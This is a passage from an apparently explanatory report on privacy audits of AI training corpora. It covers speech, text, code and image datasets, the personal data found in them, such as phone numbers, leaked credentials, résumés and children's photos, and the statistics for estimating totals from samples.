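| Weight | 25% | 16% | 44% |
| Education | 15% | 11% | 58% |

Gender is easy to hear, and closed models averaged lower largely because GPT-4o-Audio refused 63% of the gender questions. The results for income and education are more surprising, but they vary widely between models. Qwen3-Omni-Flash was right about income 61% of the time and Kimi-Audio 2%.

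To check whether the models were using the voice, Wang and colleagues also gave them transcripts alone, and accuracy fell below random guessing. They then asked the same questions with empty audio. The stronger models gave different answers when the audio contained a real voice, while some weaker ones gave a similar spread of answers in both cases, which suggests they were guessing.

These checks don't fully separate the voice from the rest of the recording. Most of the clips came from public lectures, and a speaker at a wealthy institution may have a better microphone and a quieter hall. A model could guess income from the recording quality rather than the voice. The evidence for gender and accent is more convincing, since people can hear both. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

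A recording with no names or numbers can still contain personal information. For example, a strong regional accent could be enough to identify a speaker in a small group, but an auditor would not find it by searching the transcript.

### Disguising a voice

A developer who wants to keep the speech but hide the speakers can replace their voices. One method, voice conversion, alters the sound directly. Another transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read it out, which usually hides the speaker better but loses more of the delivery. When Kacprzak and colleagues used the second method, a program that recognised an average of 71% of emotions in the original recordings recognised 29% in the new ones, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four emotions. The share of words a speech recogniser got wrong rose from about 2% to 11%.

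Researchers test these methods by simulating an attack. They disguise recordings of known speakers with the same software, train a matching system on disguised speech, and use it to try to match the known speakers to the disguised recordings. In this test, a high equal error rate is a good result. According to *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026), 0% means that the attacker can identify every speaker and 50% means that the attacker is guessing.

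A good score can reflect a weak attacker. Tomashenko and colleagues describe four systems from a 2024 competition that had equal error rates of at least 40% in the standard test. When other researchers competed to build better attacks, all four dropped into the 20% to 30% class. The organisers have since strengthened the standard attacker, and *LiveAnon* (2026) warns against comparing 2026 scores with those from 2024.

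The equal error rate is also an average, so it can look good even when a few people's speech remains easy to recognise. Rhythm and the length of sounds can still identify a speaker after the tone of voice has changed. The standard privacy tests use clean recordings of adults reading English aloud, one at a time, so they provide little evidence of how well the methods would protect children, or two people talking over each other on a bad phone line.

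Background sounds can also identify people, such as a station announcement that reveals where someone is. If a podcast guest says his sister's name and address, changing his voice would not protect her, because the recording would still contain both.

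## What have audits found in text and code corpora?

Text is easier to search than speech, and auditors have estimated the number of email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers in some whole corpora. Most of these estimates date from 2023 and cover English web text. Far fewer audits cover code or other languages, or look for details such as illnesses and criminal records.

### C4 and the Pile

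In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) ran Presidio and a set of regular expressions over the Pile and C4. C4 has 365 million English documents from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. For C4, they checked by hand 200 detections from each method for each type of personal information. Each figure in the table is the number of detections in C4 multiplied by the share that proved correct.

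| Type | Presidio: flags | Presidio: probably genuine | Patterns: flags | Patterns: probably genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 19.6 million | 18.7 million | 22.3 million | 15.1 million |
| Email address | 9.1 million | 9.0 million | 8.7 million | 6.5 million |
| IP address | 1.9 million | 490,000 | 1.4 million | 550,000 |
| International bank account number | 4,800 | 4,700 | 54,000 | 4,000 |
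| Credit card number | 61,000 | 1,500 | 345,000 | 1,700 |
| US social security number | 2.4 million | 0 | 5.3 million | 0 |

The patterns flagged eleven times as many bank account numbers as Presidio did, but the corrected estimates are close. The estimates for credit card numbers also agree, though this may be luck, since they rest on five correct detections by Presidio and one by the patterns.

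The zeros for social security numbers are misleading. All 400 flagged numbers the auditors checked were false alarms, but while reading C4 they came across a list of dead Americans' names, locations and social security numbers. A sample of 200 can easily miss the real numbers among millions of false flags.

Subramani and colleagues also read the 100 C4 documents with the most detections, which had between 999 and 6,888 each. Of these, 31 were lists of mobile phone numbers with the owners' full names and phone companies. Eight were US voter lists with names, addresses and voter ID numbers, and another eight listed IP addresses and the companies they belonged to. Five were family trees, and five were logs of bank transactions that gave the account number but not the holder's name. The other 43 were lists of items such as book numbers, product codes and map coordinates.

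A developer can delete documents like these without losing much useful text, but the 100 documents contain less than one in 2,000 of Presidio's detections. About 98% of the documents with any detections have six or fewer.

Presidio also flagged 1.4 billion names in C4, of which about half were correct. A name is more worrying when it appears next to another identifier. Almost 2.5% of Presidio's detections had a different type of identifier within 200 characters, and these pairs often included a name.

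### Ten corpora compared

Elazar and colleagues used patterns to search ten English corpora for three types of identifier, and checked 100 random matches of each type in each corpus. The table gives their estimates for seven of the corpora. The last two columns divide those estimates by the number of tokens in the corpus.

| Corpus | Email addresses | Phone numbers | IP addresses | Emails per million tokens | Phone numbers per million tokens |
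|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mC4-en (web) | 201 million | 4 billion | 97.8 million | 74 | 1,480 |
| OSCAR (web) | 62.8 million | 107 million | 3.2 million | 132 | 225 |
| RedPajama (mixed) | 35.2 million | 70.2 million | 1.1 million | 34 | 69 |
| The Pile (mixed) | 19.8 million | 38 million | 4 million | 69 | 133 |
| C4 (web) | 7.6 million | 19.7 million | 0.8 million | 49 | 128 |
| The Stack (code) | 4.3 million | 45.4 million | 4.4 million | 3 | 30 |
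| S2ORC (academic papers) | 0.6 million | 1.4 million | 0 | 11 | 23 |

Elazar and colleagues single out mC4-en as having the most personal information, even relative to its size. It does have the most phone numbers and IP addresses per token, but OSCAR has nearly twice as many email addresses per token as mC4-en.

These are counts of occurrences, so they overstate the number of people. A business that prints its phone number on every page of its website adds to the count each time. About half of the documents in RedPajama are also duplicates, as are more than 60% of those in the Pile, whose makers deliberately included some sources more than once.

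The estimates for C4 are close to those from the earlier audit, which makes both more believable. The figure of 38 million phone numbers in the Pile is less certain. In the earlier audit, Presidio flagged 23 million and the patterns flagged 74 million, and the auditors did not check by hand how many were correct.

Some of C4's phone numbers come from a reverse phone lookup site, where visitors enter a number to find out whose it is. Elazar and colleagues found its pages by looking for unusually large groups of documents with the same length. The site had generated a page for each number from a template, so the pages were almost identical. A developer can use the same check to find other directories, without needing a detector for personal information.

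### Newer corpora and other languages

Similar counts for newer corpora are rare. FineWeb2, for example, has about five billion documents in more than 1,000 languages. Its makers masked email addresses and public IP addresses, but names and phone numbers may remain, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model trained partly on FineWeb2.

The best evidence on how well that masking worked comes from *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026), an audit in which an AI agent looked for defects of any kind in the 26.5 million Slovak documents. In a sample, 3.74% of documents contained a placeholder for a masked email address, and 0.009% still contained a real address. If the sample is typical, about 990,000 Slovak documents have a placeholder and about 2,400 have an address that the masking missed. The number of missed addresses may be higher, because the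 masking and the count could both miss an address written as "jana (at) example.sk".

The agent's three main runs produced seven findings, mostly about spam and Czech text labelled as Slovak, and none about personal information. In another run, a stronger model reported the email placeholders as a defect. An agent told to find problems in general may therefore mistake privacy protection for damage to the text, so a developer who wants a privacy audit should ask for one explicitly.

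*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes a search index for the FineWeb2 text in four languages. The index answers every query within two seconds, so a developer could use a similar index to answer removal requests. The project was meant to find harmful content, and the paper does not estimate how much personal information the text contains.

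Openly licensed text can contain as much about people as ordinary web text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed material. The corpus includes British parliamentary debates, 40 million pages of US court decisions, and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. Court decisions routinely name the people involved and describe their divorces, injuries or crimes. The makers masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses before training their own models, but they distribute the corpus in a fairly raw form, so other developers have to mask these details themselves.

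*Lexical and Statistical Analysis of Bangla Newspaper and Literature* (2026) reports far more identifiers in Bangla newspapers than in literary works. In the literary corpus, the word for a bank account appeared 78 times, but a suitable number followed it only seven times. The patterns for phone and identity numbers look for English labels such as "Ph:" and "Aadhar Number" (Aadhaar is India's national identity number), so they would miss numbers with a Bangla label. The study also did not check whether any of the numbers were real.

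### Names and passwords in source code

Source code contains personal information in places that ordinary web pages don't have. Authors often put their name and email address in the licence notice at the top of a file, and programmers sometimes leave a password in the line that connects to a database.

The BigCode project, an open research collaboration, studied this in The Stack, its large collection of source code. *SantaCoder* (2023) describes a first attempt, in which twelve members labelled 400 files that were likely to contain personal information. For *StarCoder* (2023), the project paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to label 12,000 files of about 50 lines each. They marked 22,950 items, including these:

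| Type | In a licence notice | Placeholder or example | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 3,141 | 1,407 | 5,470 |
| Name | 3,105 | 318 | 2,477 |
| Username | 503 | 328 | 780 |

More than half of the names were in licence notices, where authors usually put them voluntarily to get credit for their work. BigCode thought these names might not need masking, but its detector was poor at telling them apart from other names, so it treated all names alike.

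The labellers also marked 2,526 IP addresses, 598 passwords and 308 secret keys. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes all 22,950 items as "secrets", but passwords and keys make up only 4% of them.

These figures do not measure how common personal information is in The Stack, because BigCode chose about 7,100 of the files from those that automated tools had already flagged. It wanted enough examples of rare types to train a detector. Existing tools were not accurate enough, and fewer than 4% of the keys flagged by one set of patterns were real.

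BigCode then ran its own detector over all 815 GB of StarCoder's training data. This took 800 hours on graphics processors, which would cost $1,600 at two dollars an hour. BigCode did not look for ID numbers, since the labellers had found only about half of them, and it left usernames in the code because the detector made too many mistakes. In discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it replaced participants' usernames but not those of other people they mentioned. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes the same gap in the next version. In that version's scientific papers, BigCode masked only email addresses.

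### Passwords and keys that still work

In June 2026, Truffle Security published the results of a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. The company sells software that finds leaked credentials, which are passwords, keys and tokens that give access to an account or service. The scan covered 187 million files. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, reports 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

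Truffle Security has a commercial interest in a large number, and it explains that it also works with Hugging Face, whose automated checks include its scanner. But its count is more reliable than most of those above because the software tests each credential by trying to use it. For example, it can use an Amazon cloud key to request the account's identity from Amazon. If Amazon accepts the key, it is real, whereas someone who checks a phone number by eye has to judge from the surrounding text.

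This test misses credentials that worked when the dataset was made but that their owners have since cancelled, as well as any types the scanner isn't built to recognise. Repeating the scan may also give a lower count, because the company has been asking service providers to cancel the exposed keys.

A working credential may not give access to personal information. The finds included 8,594 database logins, but many of the databases had names like "test" and "myfirstdatabase", and the median size for one common type was 2.8 megabytes. Some were much larger, including one of 618 gigabytes. Truffle Security measured the databases' sizes and settings without opening the records, so it generally could not tell how many people they covered.

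The exception is a credential that gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or about 300 million people. That is about 1,300 bytes per person, enough for a name, an address and a few other details, so the estimate is at least plausible. But Ayrey leaves the details for a later post, and the estimate is much less certain than the number of working credentials. The records were not in the dataset itself, so a detector for names or addresses would not have found them.

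Some credentials came from chatbot conversations. Someone working with a Brazilian lending company's systems pasted code containing an Amazon key into a chatbot, and the conversation ended up in a public collection called LMSYS-Chat-1M. About 18 copies of it were on Hugging Face. In an earlier scan of 2.67 billion web pages from Common Crawl, Truffle Security found nearly 12,000 working credentials, according to TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset*. A developer checking a corpus before training can mask everything that looks like a key without testing whether each one works.

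### Health, disability and crime

Pattern searches cannot find a sentence saying that a named person has epilepsy or once went to prison. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* reports one of the few searches for such details in a web corpus. It uses a Japanese legal category that includes race, beliefs, medical history, disability, criminal record and having been the victim of a crime.

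In one audit, a name detector found people's names in 1.06 million of 2.61 million Japanese texts from Common Crawl. Two small language models then searched those texts for sensitive details about identifiable people. A larger model checked the 2,373 texts that the first model had flagged and the second had flagged with at least 80% confidence. After this check and some corrections by hand, 1,216 texts remained. The most common subjects were medical history (377 texts), disability (316) and criminal proceedings (143). The researchers also added a label for sexual orientation and gender identity, which the legal list of sensitive information did not cover well, and applied it to 65 texts.

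This is about one text in 2,100, but the true share is probably several times higher, because the method kept only texts on which the models agreed. One of the small models, Gemma, had flagged 72,262 texts on its own. The researchers read 100 of these and found that 11 had been flagged correctly, which suggests that about 8,000 of the texts contain sensitive details. Because the sample was so small, the number could be from about 4,000 to 14,000.

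The full corpus has 184 million texts. About 86,000 of them would contain sensitive details about a named person at the lower rate, and about 560,000 at Gemma's rate. Neither figure includes texts about people who can be identified but aren't named.

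## What have audits found in image datasets?

Image datasets contain many people, even when their makers were collecting pictures of something else. One example is ImageNet, part of which researchers have used since 2012 to train and compare programs that recognise objects. That part has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, such as dog breeds and musical instruments.

### Two counts of the people in ImageNet

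Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, used InsightFace, a free face analysis toolkit, and found 101,070 people in these photographs. They compared this with an earlier count of 132,201 people in the training images alone, made with DEX, a model that estimates age and sex. The DEX count seems to come from *Auditing ImageNet* (2019), which labelled the apparent age and sex of people throughout the training images.

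Prabhu and Birhane put the share of people at 7.6% using InsightFace and 10.3% using DEX. These percentages are the number of people divided by the number of images, and one image can show several people. InsightFace detected at least one face in 83,436 images, or about 6.3%.

According to Prabhu and Birhane, DEX's count is higher because it has more false alarms. DEX's results also leave out the 50,000 validation images, but this hardly affects the comparison. On the training images alone, InsightFace's figure is still 7.6%, and DEX found 35% more people than InsightFace did.

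The two models agree closely on which categories contain the most people (a correlation of 0.97), but much less on the average age of the people in each category (0.57). An auditor could use either model to decide which categories to check first, but shouldn't trust either to count children. Prabhu and Birhane combined the models' output with manual checks and found children in 30 categories, including "crib", "bib" and "sunscreen".

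The auditors also looked for sexual pictures and pictures taken without consent. Software scored the images for sexual content, and the auditors chose five categories that scored highly and showed mostly young women: bikinis, two kinds of swimsuit, miniskirts and bras. This left about 7,000 images for five volunteers to review. All five agreed that 61 were voyeuristic beach photographs, upskirt pictures, pornography or pictures of exposed private parts. The shortlist saved the volunteers from viewing more than 99% of the dataset, but they would have missed any similar pictures in the other categories.

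### Children and patients in LAION

LAION-5B has 5.85 billion images with captions but no categories, so auditors have mostly searched it for particular people or kinds of picture. Human Rights Watch (2024) found 170 photographs of Brazilian children. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported 190 of Australian children. The captions or links gave some of the children's names, and many photographs came with information on when and where they were taken. The caption and embedded data for a photograph of one newborn in Brazil gave the baby's name and the exact location of the hospital.

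For each country, Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B, or fewer than 5,850 images. It says its counts are probably large underestimates, which is surely right, but they can't be scaled up to the whole dataset. If the images reviewed were a random sample, the 190 photographs would mean that Australian children appear in more than 3% of the dataset, although only about 0.3% of the world's people live in Australia. Human Rights Watch must have searched where it expected to find such photographs, but its reports do not explain how it chose which images to review.

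Many of the photographs do not seem to appear in online searches, and few people had seen them before. One was a still from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted", which keeps a video out of YouTube's search results. A developer therefore cannot assume that a picture in a web crawl was easy to find before the crawl.

LAION confirmed that the photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch confirmed that they were gone from the new version. LAION also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the photographs off the internet, and that this was the most effective protection. Deleting a row from a dataset does leave the photograph online, where other crawlers can collect it, but families are unlikely to act on a photograph if they do not know that a dataset links to it.

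A California artist who uses the name Lapine found medical photos of herself in LAION-5B. Biometric Update's *Private medical record photos spotted in biometrics training dataset* describes two pictures taken after procedures to treat a genetic disorder. According to Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022), her doctor took them in 2013. She found them by uploading a recent photo of herself to Have I Been Trained, a website that searches the dataset for similar images. In PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022), she says someone stole the picture from the files of her doctor, who has since died.

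Her name was not attached to the photographs, so searching the captions for it would have missed them. An image search helped her, but other people can use the same search to gather information about someone. Hong and colleagues point out this drawback in a similar tool that LAION's developers provided.

LAION withdrew the whole LAION-5B dataset after Stanford researchers reported finding more than 1,000 illegal images of child sexual abuse in it (Fortune, 2023). It later released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B.

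### Searching for pregnancy ultrasounds

A more recent audit, *Privacy in Image Datasets* (Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), shows how to search a whole dataset for one rare kind of picture. It looked for pregnancy ultrasounds in LAION-400M, an earlier dataset of 400 million images. These scans often show the mother's name, the hospital and the date, and parents post them online to announce a pregnancy. The paper cites a survey of 117 pregnant women in which most of those who shared a scan shared it with friends or family.

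The auditors used CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. They wrote 100 descriptions, such as "Pregnancy announcement photoshoot", and gathered 22 example pictures. They compared each image in the dataset with all 122 by cosine similarity, and counted it as a probable ultrasound if its highest score was above a threshold.

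The auditors also trained classifiers on CLIP embeddings to detect pregnancy ultrasounds. The positive examples included plain scans, baby shower invitations and family photographs with someone holding a scan. The counterexamples included ordinary pictures and ultrasounds that did not show a pregnancy. Those ultrasounds are the hardest to tell apart from pregnancy scans.

One audit of an image dataset identified 833 pregnancy ultrasounds. Text recognition and a name detector then found names, places, dates and phone numbers in these images. Some images had enough information for someone to identify or impersonate the mother.

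That is about one image in 480,000, so a random 0.1% sample of the dataset would probably have contained one or none. Similarity search works much better for pictures this rare. But an auditor has to think of ultrasounds before searching for them, whereas a random sample can contain private material that nobody thought to look for.

### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues took a random sample of 12.8 million items, a thousandth of CommonPool, and searched it with Presidio and keywords. They checked flagged items by hand. To test how well faces had been blurred, they took a random sample of 100,000 images. The table shows the main counts they confirmed by hand.

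| Confirmed finding | Number | Items searched |
|---|---|---|
| Full name with sexual orientation | 22 | 12.8 million |
| Full name with religion | 42 | 12.8 million |
| Full name with race or ethnicity | 81 | 12.8 million |
| Résumé or cover letter matched to a real person | 168 | 12.8 million |
| Child's face on a site in a children's privacy scheme | 14 | 12.8 million |
| Image with a face, but none found by the blurring tool | 854 | 100,000 |

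Most of these numbers are small because the auditors counted only what they found by keyword search and then checked. They describe their results as a lower bound.

**Résumés.** Of the 805 legible résumés and cover letters left after checking 3,634 images, the auditors matched 168 to someone with a public profile or news coverage. This suggests that the full dataset has between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. (Some press reports give 142,000 as the lower figure, from an earlier version of the paper.)

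The other 637 documents may also describe real people. Only people with a public profile could pass the test, so the count leaves out those who have been most careful about their privacy. The auditors also found about 14,000 more items with résumé-related words in the captions, too many to check.

Of the 168 matched documents, 112 gave a physical address. Only 11 of these were explicitly home addresses and six were work addresses, but people usually put their home address on a résumé. Some documents gave a passport or driver's licence number, or disclosed a disability, religion or criminal record. Others contained information about people other than the author, such as referees' phone numbers and children's dates of birth. India and the United States were the most common countries.

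Three image hosts, run by Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, supplied 134 of the 168 documents, and 20 documents appeared on more than one host. A developer with little time could start with SlideShare, where people upload documents and slides. Links to items with résumé-related captions were much less likely than average to be broken, which means many of these documents stay online for years.

**Identity documents.** The auditors found pictures of credit cards with the holder's name and security code, US driver's licences, social security numbers, passports from several countries, and birth certificates, mostly of celebrities. They do not give a total. A few images showed fake documents, with captions on how to generate or buy card numbers. Many of the documents were on image-hosting sites, where it is hard to tell whether the owner uploaded a document or someone leaked it.

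The auditors also looked for people whose religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation appeared next to their name. They took items in which Presidio had flagged a name, kept only two-word names, and searched for terms such as "lesbian" and the names of religions. They then discarded phrases that did not describe the person. Eight of the 22 items about sexual orientation came from news sites. In one example, a student had given a news outlet an interview and a photograph, and the caption named the student and a queer event. The student had presumably agreed to appear in the article, but not to have the photograph and caption used as training data.

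Many of the items describe well-known people, such as the first African American president. About 113,000 items in the sample named a celebrity, and Donald Trump appeared more than twice as often as anyone else.

The three searches returned 142 different items, 139 of which showed a face. The blurring tool had marked a face in only 119, so a user who downloaded the dataset with the default settings would see 20 with no face blurred. Blurring also does little to protect the people in the other 119, because the caption or the text in the image still gives their name along with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

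A keyword search of the captions found images of children's passports and birth certificates, and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with the child's full name and medical condition. Many of the images came from news articles and blogs, whose authors may have had the parents' permission to publish them only there.

The auditors then tried to find children in the dataset by checking items from websites that children use. Nearly 13,000 items came from sites that Cloudflare, an internet services company, classifies as safe for children, but most showed toys and cartoons, and about a third came from a forum for radio-controlled models. The auditors also checked 315 items from sites that belong to certification schemes under the US children's privacy law. Of these, 14 showed a child's face and 14 contained a name.

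Searching certified children's sites was a poor way to find images of children. In the separate check of 100,000 random images, the auditors found 48 images of children under 13 whose faces the blurring tool had missed. That is more than three times as many as they found on the certified sites, from a sample less than a hundredth of the size. Most pictures of children seem to be on ordinary websites, so a developer who blocks only children's sites will leave nearly all of them in the dataset.

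CommonPool's download script blurs the faces that SCRFD detected, unless the user turns blurring off. In the random sample, SCRFD found a face in about 25,000 images and Amazon's Rekognition in about 19,000. Only Rekognition found a real face in 854 images, which suggests that SCRFD missed faces in 100 to 119 million images across the full dataset.

Most of those faces cover less than 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise. But 155 of the 854 images came with a location and 52 with a name. The true number of missed faces is probably higher. In roughly 1,500 other images, both detectors found a face but Rekognition found more than the other detector did, and the auditors did not check these by hand. They also could not count faces that both detectors missed.

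Some links point to pictures that the public can no longer see. About a fifth of the broken links failed because the website denied access. One site, which supplied about 0.4% of CommonPool, or some 50 million items, now shows a login page. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether it already did when the curators collected the data.

### The curators' case, and the site owners' wishes

CommonPool's curators had warned users that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data. They blurred faces and filtered out sexual content. The site that distributes the dataset also works with a service that lets people search for their own data and ask for its removal. The curators meant the dataset for academic research and said they did not condone using it to train deployed models.

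The curators' warning is useful to a developer who reads it, but it doesn't help the people in the pictures. The curators released the table of links and captions under a licence that allows commercial use, and some people who reported technical problems said they were downloading it for a company. To make the blurring work, the curators also published the position of every detected face, which unintentionally lets anyone cut the faces out.

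*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined whether websites had allowed anyone to collect the images. It covered the 50 web domains that supplied the most items with English captions, about 45% of all such items. Two people read each site's terms of service. About 60% of the items from these domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping, the automated copying of content.

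Such a ban does not show what the people in the photographs wanted, because the site's owner writes the terms. A site that allows scraping may also host a picture of someone who would object. Lee and colleagues also point out that the table gives the address of the image but not of the page where it appeared. As a result, an auditor often can't tell whether a photograph came from a newspaper or a family blog, which matters a great deal in judging whether the photograph is private.

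They also found that about 2.5% of the English items had a copyright notice, mostly in the camera metadata. Such notices often name the photographer, so a developer who removes names from metadata should also remove them from the copyright field. Between 9% and 13% of images had a watermark, which can also contain a name. One watermark detector had an F1 of 97% on a standard test set but only 47% on images from CommonPool, partly because it flagged other text as watermarks.

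No comparable audit seems to exist for people in video datasets. A developer with a video corpus would need to check a sample of frames for faces and documents, and search the audio for spoken names and addresses.

### Handling private images during an audit

Auditors have to look at private material to confirm that it is there, and what they publish can lead other people to it. Prabhu and Birhane used commercial image search engines to identify women in ImageNet's swimwear and underwear categories. They could easily name many of the women, including teachers, medical professionals and professors. They alerted ImageNet's curators but did not publish how many people they had identified or where the pictures were, for fear of drawing attention to them.

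They did, however, publish their list of the 61 sexual and voyeuristic images so that other researchers could study the images, and deal with them in countries where possessing some of them may be a crime. The list also shows anyone with a copy of ImageNet where to find the images. Sending it only to the curators would have avoided this, but other people with copies would not have known which images to delete.

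Human Rights Watch told LAION about the Australian photographs at least a month before publishing and did not print the children's names. But it described some pictures in enough detail that a person with an old copy of the dataset and a search tool could probably find those pictures. Readers may find specific cases more convincing than totals, and the details may have helped to get the photographs removed, but they also make the children easier to trace.

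Hong and colleagues disguised their examples much more heavily. They replaced names and numbers, reworded the captions, covered the faces and added false details. They then checked that searching for the altered text did not lead to the original item. This protects people well, but readers cannot verify the examples. Their university's ethics board had decided that the study did not count as research on human subjects, because the data came from the web, so the auditors took these precautions by choice.

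An audit can also create new collections of private material. Lohanimit and colleagues scraped more pregnancy ultrasounds from the web to train their classifiers, although they hid faces and private details in the examples they published. Hong and colleagues looked up the people named in résumés, which left them with documents linked to confirmed identities. They therefore stored both the images and anything that could lead back to them on a secure server. A row number can be enough, because anyone with the public table can use it to find the image.

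Hong and colleagues also worried that audits like theirs might make companies more secretive about their training data. They went ahead partly because companies already disclosed little and the dataset was already widely used. A developer who audits a corpus before release has fewer of these problems, since no outsider has a copy and the report can stay inside the company. Staff still have to look at strangers' passports and medical photographs, so the developer should limit who sees them and delete the working copies after the audit.

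## How is a total worked out from a sample, and what does it miss?

Hong and colleagues checked a sample of 100,000 of CommonPool's 12.8 billion images and estimated from it that the blurring tool missed every face in 100 to 119 million images across the whole dataset. A developer can estimate totals for a corpus in the same way before training. The range accounts only for sampling error. Detector errors, duplicates and dead links need separate corrections, and some of these change a total far more than a bigger sample would.

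### From a sample to a range

The auditors confirmed 854 such images, or 0.854% of the sample, and 0.854% of 12.8 billion is 109 million. A different random sample would have given a slightly different count. The standard error measures how much the share typically varies between samples. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* items,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error here is 0.029 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.797% to 0.911%, or 102 to 117 million images. If auditors drew many samples and worked out an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true number.

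The published range is wider because the paper makes several estimates. With three 95% intervals, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%. The Bonferroni correction brings this down to 5% by allowing each interval a third of that, or 1.67%, which means replacing 1.96 with 2.394. Hong and colleagues do not state how many estimates they adjusted for, but three reproduces all their ranges, after rounding the ends outwards:

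| Finding | Count in the sample | Scaled up | Plain 95% interval | Adjusted for three estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with only missed faces | 854 in 100,000 | 109 million | 102–117 million | 100–119 million |
| Résumés matched to a real person | 168 in 12.8 million | 168,000 | 142,000–194,000 | 136,000–200,000 |
| Items from certified children's sites | 315 in 12.8 million | 315,000 | 280,000–350,000 | 272,000–358,000 |

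Some press reports give 142,000 résumés, which is the lower end of the interval without the correction, so the earlier version of the paper probably didn't apply one.

For rare items, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root. The square root of 168 is about 13, and 168 ± 2.394 × 13 gives 137 to 199, or a résumé range of 137,000 to 199,000. The precision therefore depends on how many cases the auditor finds, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset.

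Larson and Leach found sensitive personal data in 15,956 of their 400,000 scanned pages, all of which people had read. A random sample of 2,400 pages would typically have contained about 96 of the affected pages and given an interval of 12,800 to 19,100 for the total. That is a decent estimate from reading 0.6% of the pages, but it would have left nearly all the affected pages unidentified.

### Subtracting false alarms

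Subramani and colleagues ran their R&R patterns over the whole Pile, so they needed a sample only to estimate precision, the share of flags that were correct. R&R flagged 1,275,862 phone numbers without a country code. Precision was 21.8%, so they expected 278,332 of those flags to be correct. For email addresses, precision was 77%, so they expected 12.6 million of the 16.4 million flags to be correct.

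An auditor has to weight the hand-checked sample to match the corpus. Without weighting, the sample's 86% precision for email addresses would have given a total of 14 million.

About 61 of the 250 phone numbers checked were genuine. If those 250 are treated as a simple random sample, the precision is 19% to 30%, which implies 243,000 to 379,000 genuine phone numbers. Elazar and colleagues estimated 38 million in the same corpus, although both tools look for North American numbers. That is over 120 times R&R's total, even when R&R's total includes numbers that start with +1. Hand-checks of the older patterns gave very different precisions, and R&R's stricter rules also discard some genuine numbers. A confidence interval for either total would not have shown a gap this large.

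### Adding what the detector missed

If an auditor knows a detector's recall, the full correction is

total = flags × precision / recall.

Nobody has measured R&R's recall on the Pile. If it were 80%, the total of 278,332 phone numbers would rise to about 348,000, and if it were 40%, to about 696,000.

Both rates are available for CommonPool's faces. *DataComp* (2023), the curators' paper, reports a test of the face detectors on 3,293 random images from the dataset. Hong and colleagues found that SCRFD had marked an average of 0.558 face boxes per image in a sample of 1,000 images, which scales up to 7.1 billion boxes across the dataset. With a precision of 75.87% and a recall of 90.53%, about 5.4 billion of those boxes contain real faces, and SCRFD missed another 570 million faces. The 570 million is a rough figure, but it is much larger than 109 million because it also includes missed faces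 in images where SCRFD found someone else.

Epidemiologists have a formula that does not require anyone to check the flags. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the fact that flags consist of true cases the test caught and harmless ones it got wrong:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

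Sensitivity is the medical term for recall. Specificity is the share of harmless items that the detector does not flag, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. Suppose a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 19,400 of a million documents. The formula gives (0.0194 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1), which is 0.0094 / 0.94, or 1%, so 10,000 documents contain an identifier.

The formula works badly when identifiers are rare, because it subtracts one small number from another. If the auditor measured a false-positive rate of 1% on 1,000 harmless documents, the true rate could easily be 0.4% or 1.6%, so the estimated total could be anywhere from 3,600 to 16,300 documents. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the estimate would be negative. Checking 250 of the flags by hand to estimate how many flags are correct, then dividing that number by recall, would give a range of about 8,700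 to 11,300, if the recall figure is right.

Edwards and colleagues have a similar difficulty in their own example. They correct an HIV rate of 5.3% among pregnant women to 2.4%, but the corrected figure has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the specificity estimate is based on only 32 people.

### Comparing two detectors

An auditor who doesn't know either detector's recall can estimate it from how much their findings overlap. Suppose one finds 900 genuine items, another finds 800, and 720 are the same. The second detector found 720 of the first one's 900, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the items, there are 800 / 0.8 = 1,000. In general, as Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, explain,

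total = *A* × *B* / both.

Together the detectors found 980 different items, so they missed about 20.

This estimate assumes that all items are equally easy to find. If the corpus also has 500 people whom the text describes without naming, and both detectors look only for names, the counts are still 900, 800 and 720 and the estimate is still 1,000, but the true total is 1,500. The estimate is also too low, though by less, whenever items that are hard for one detector to find are also hard for the other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources to test for this kind of dependence. A third name detector would not help find the unnamed people, but having a person read a random sample of the text would.

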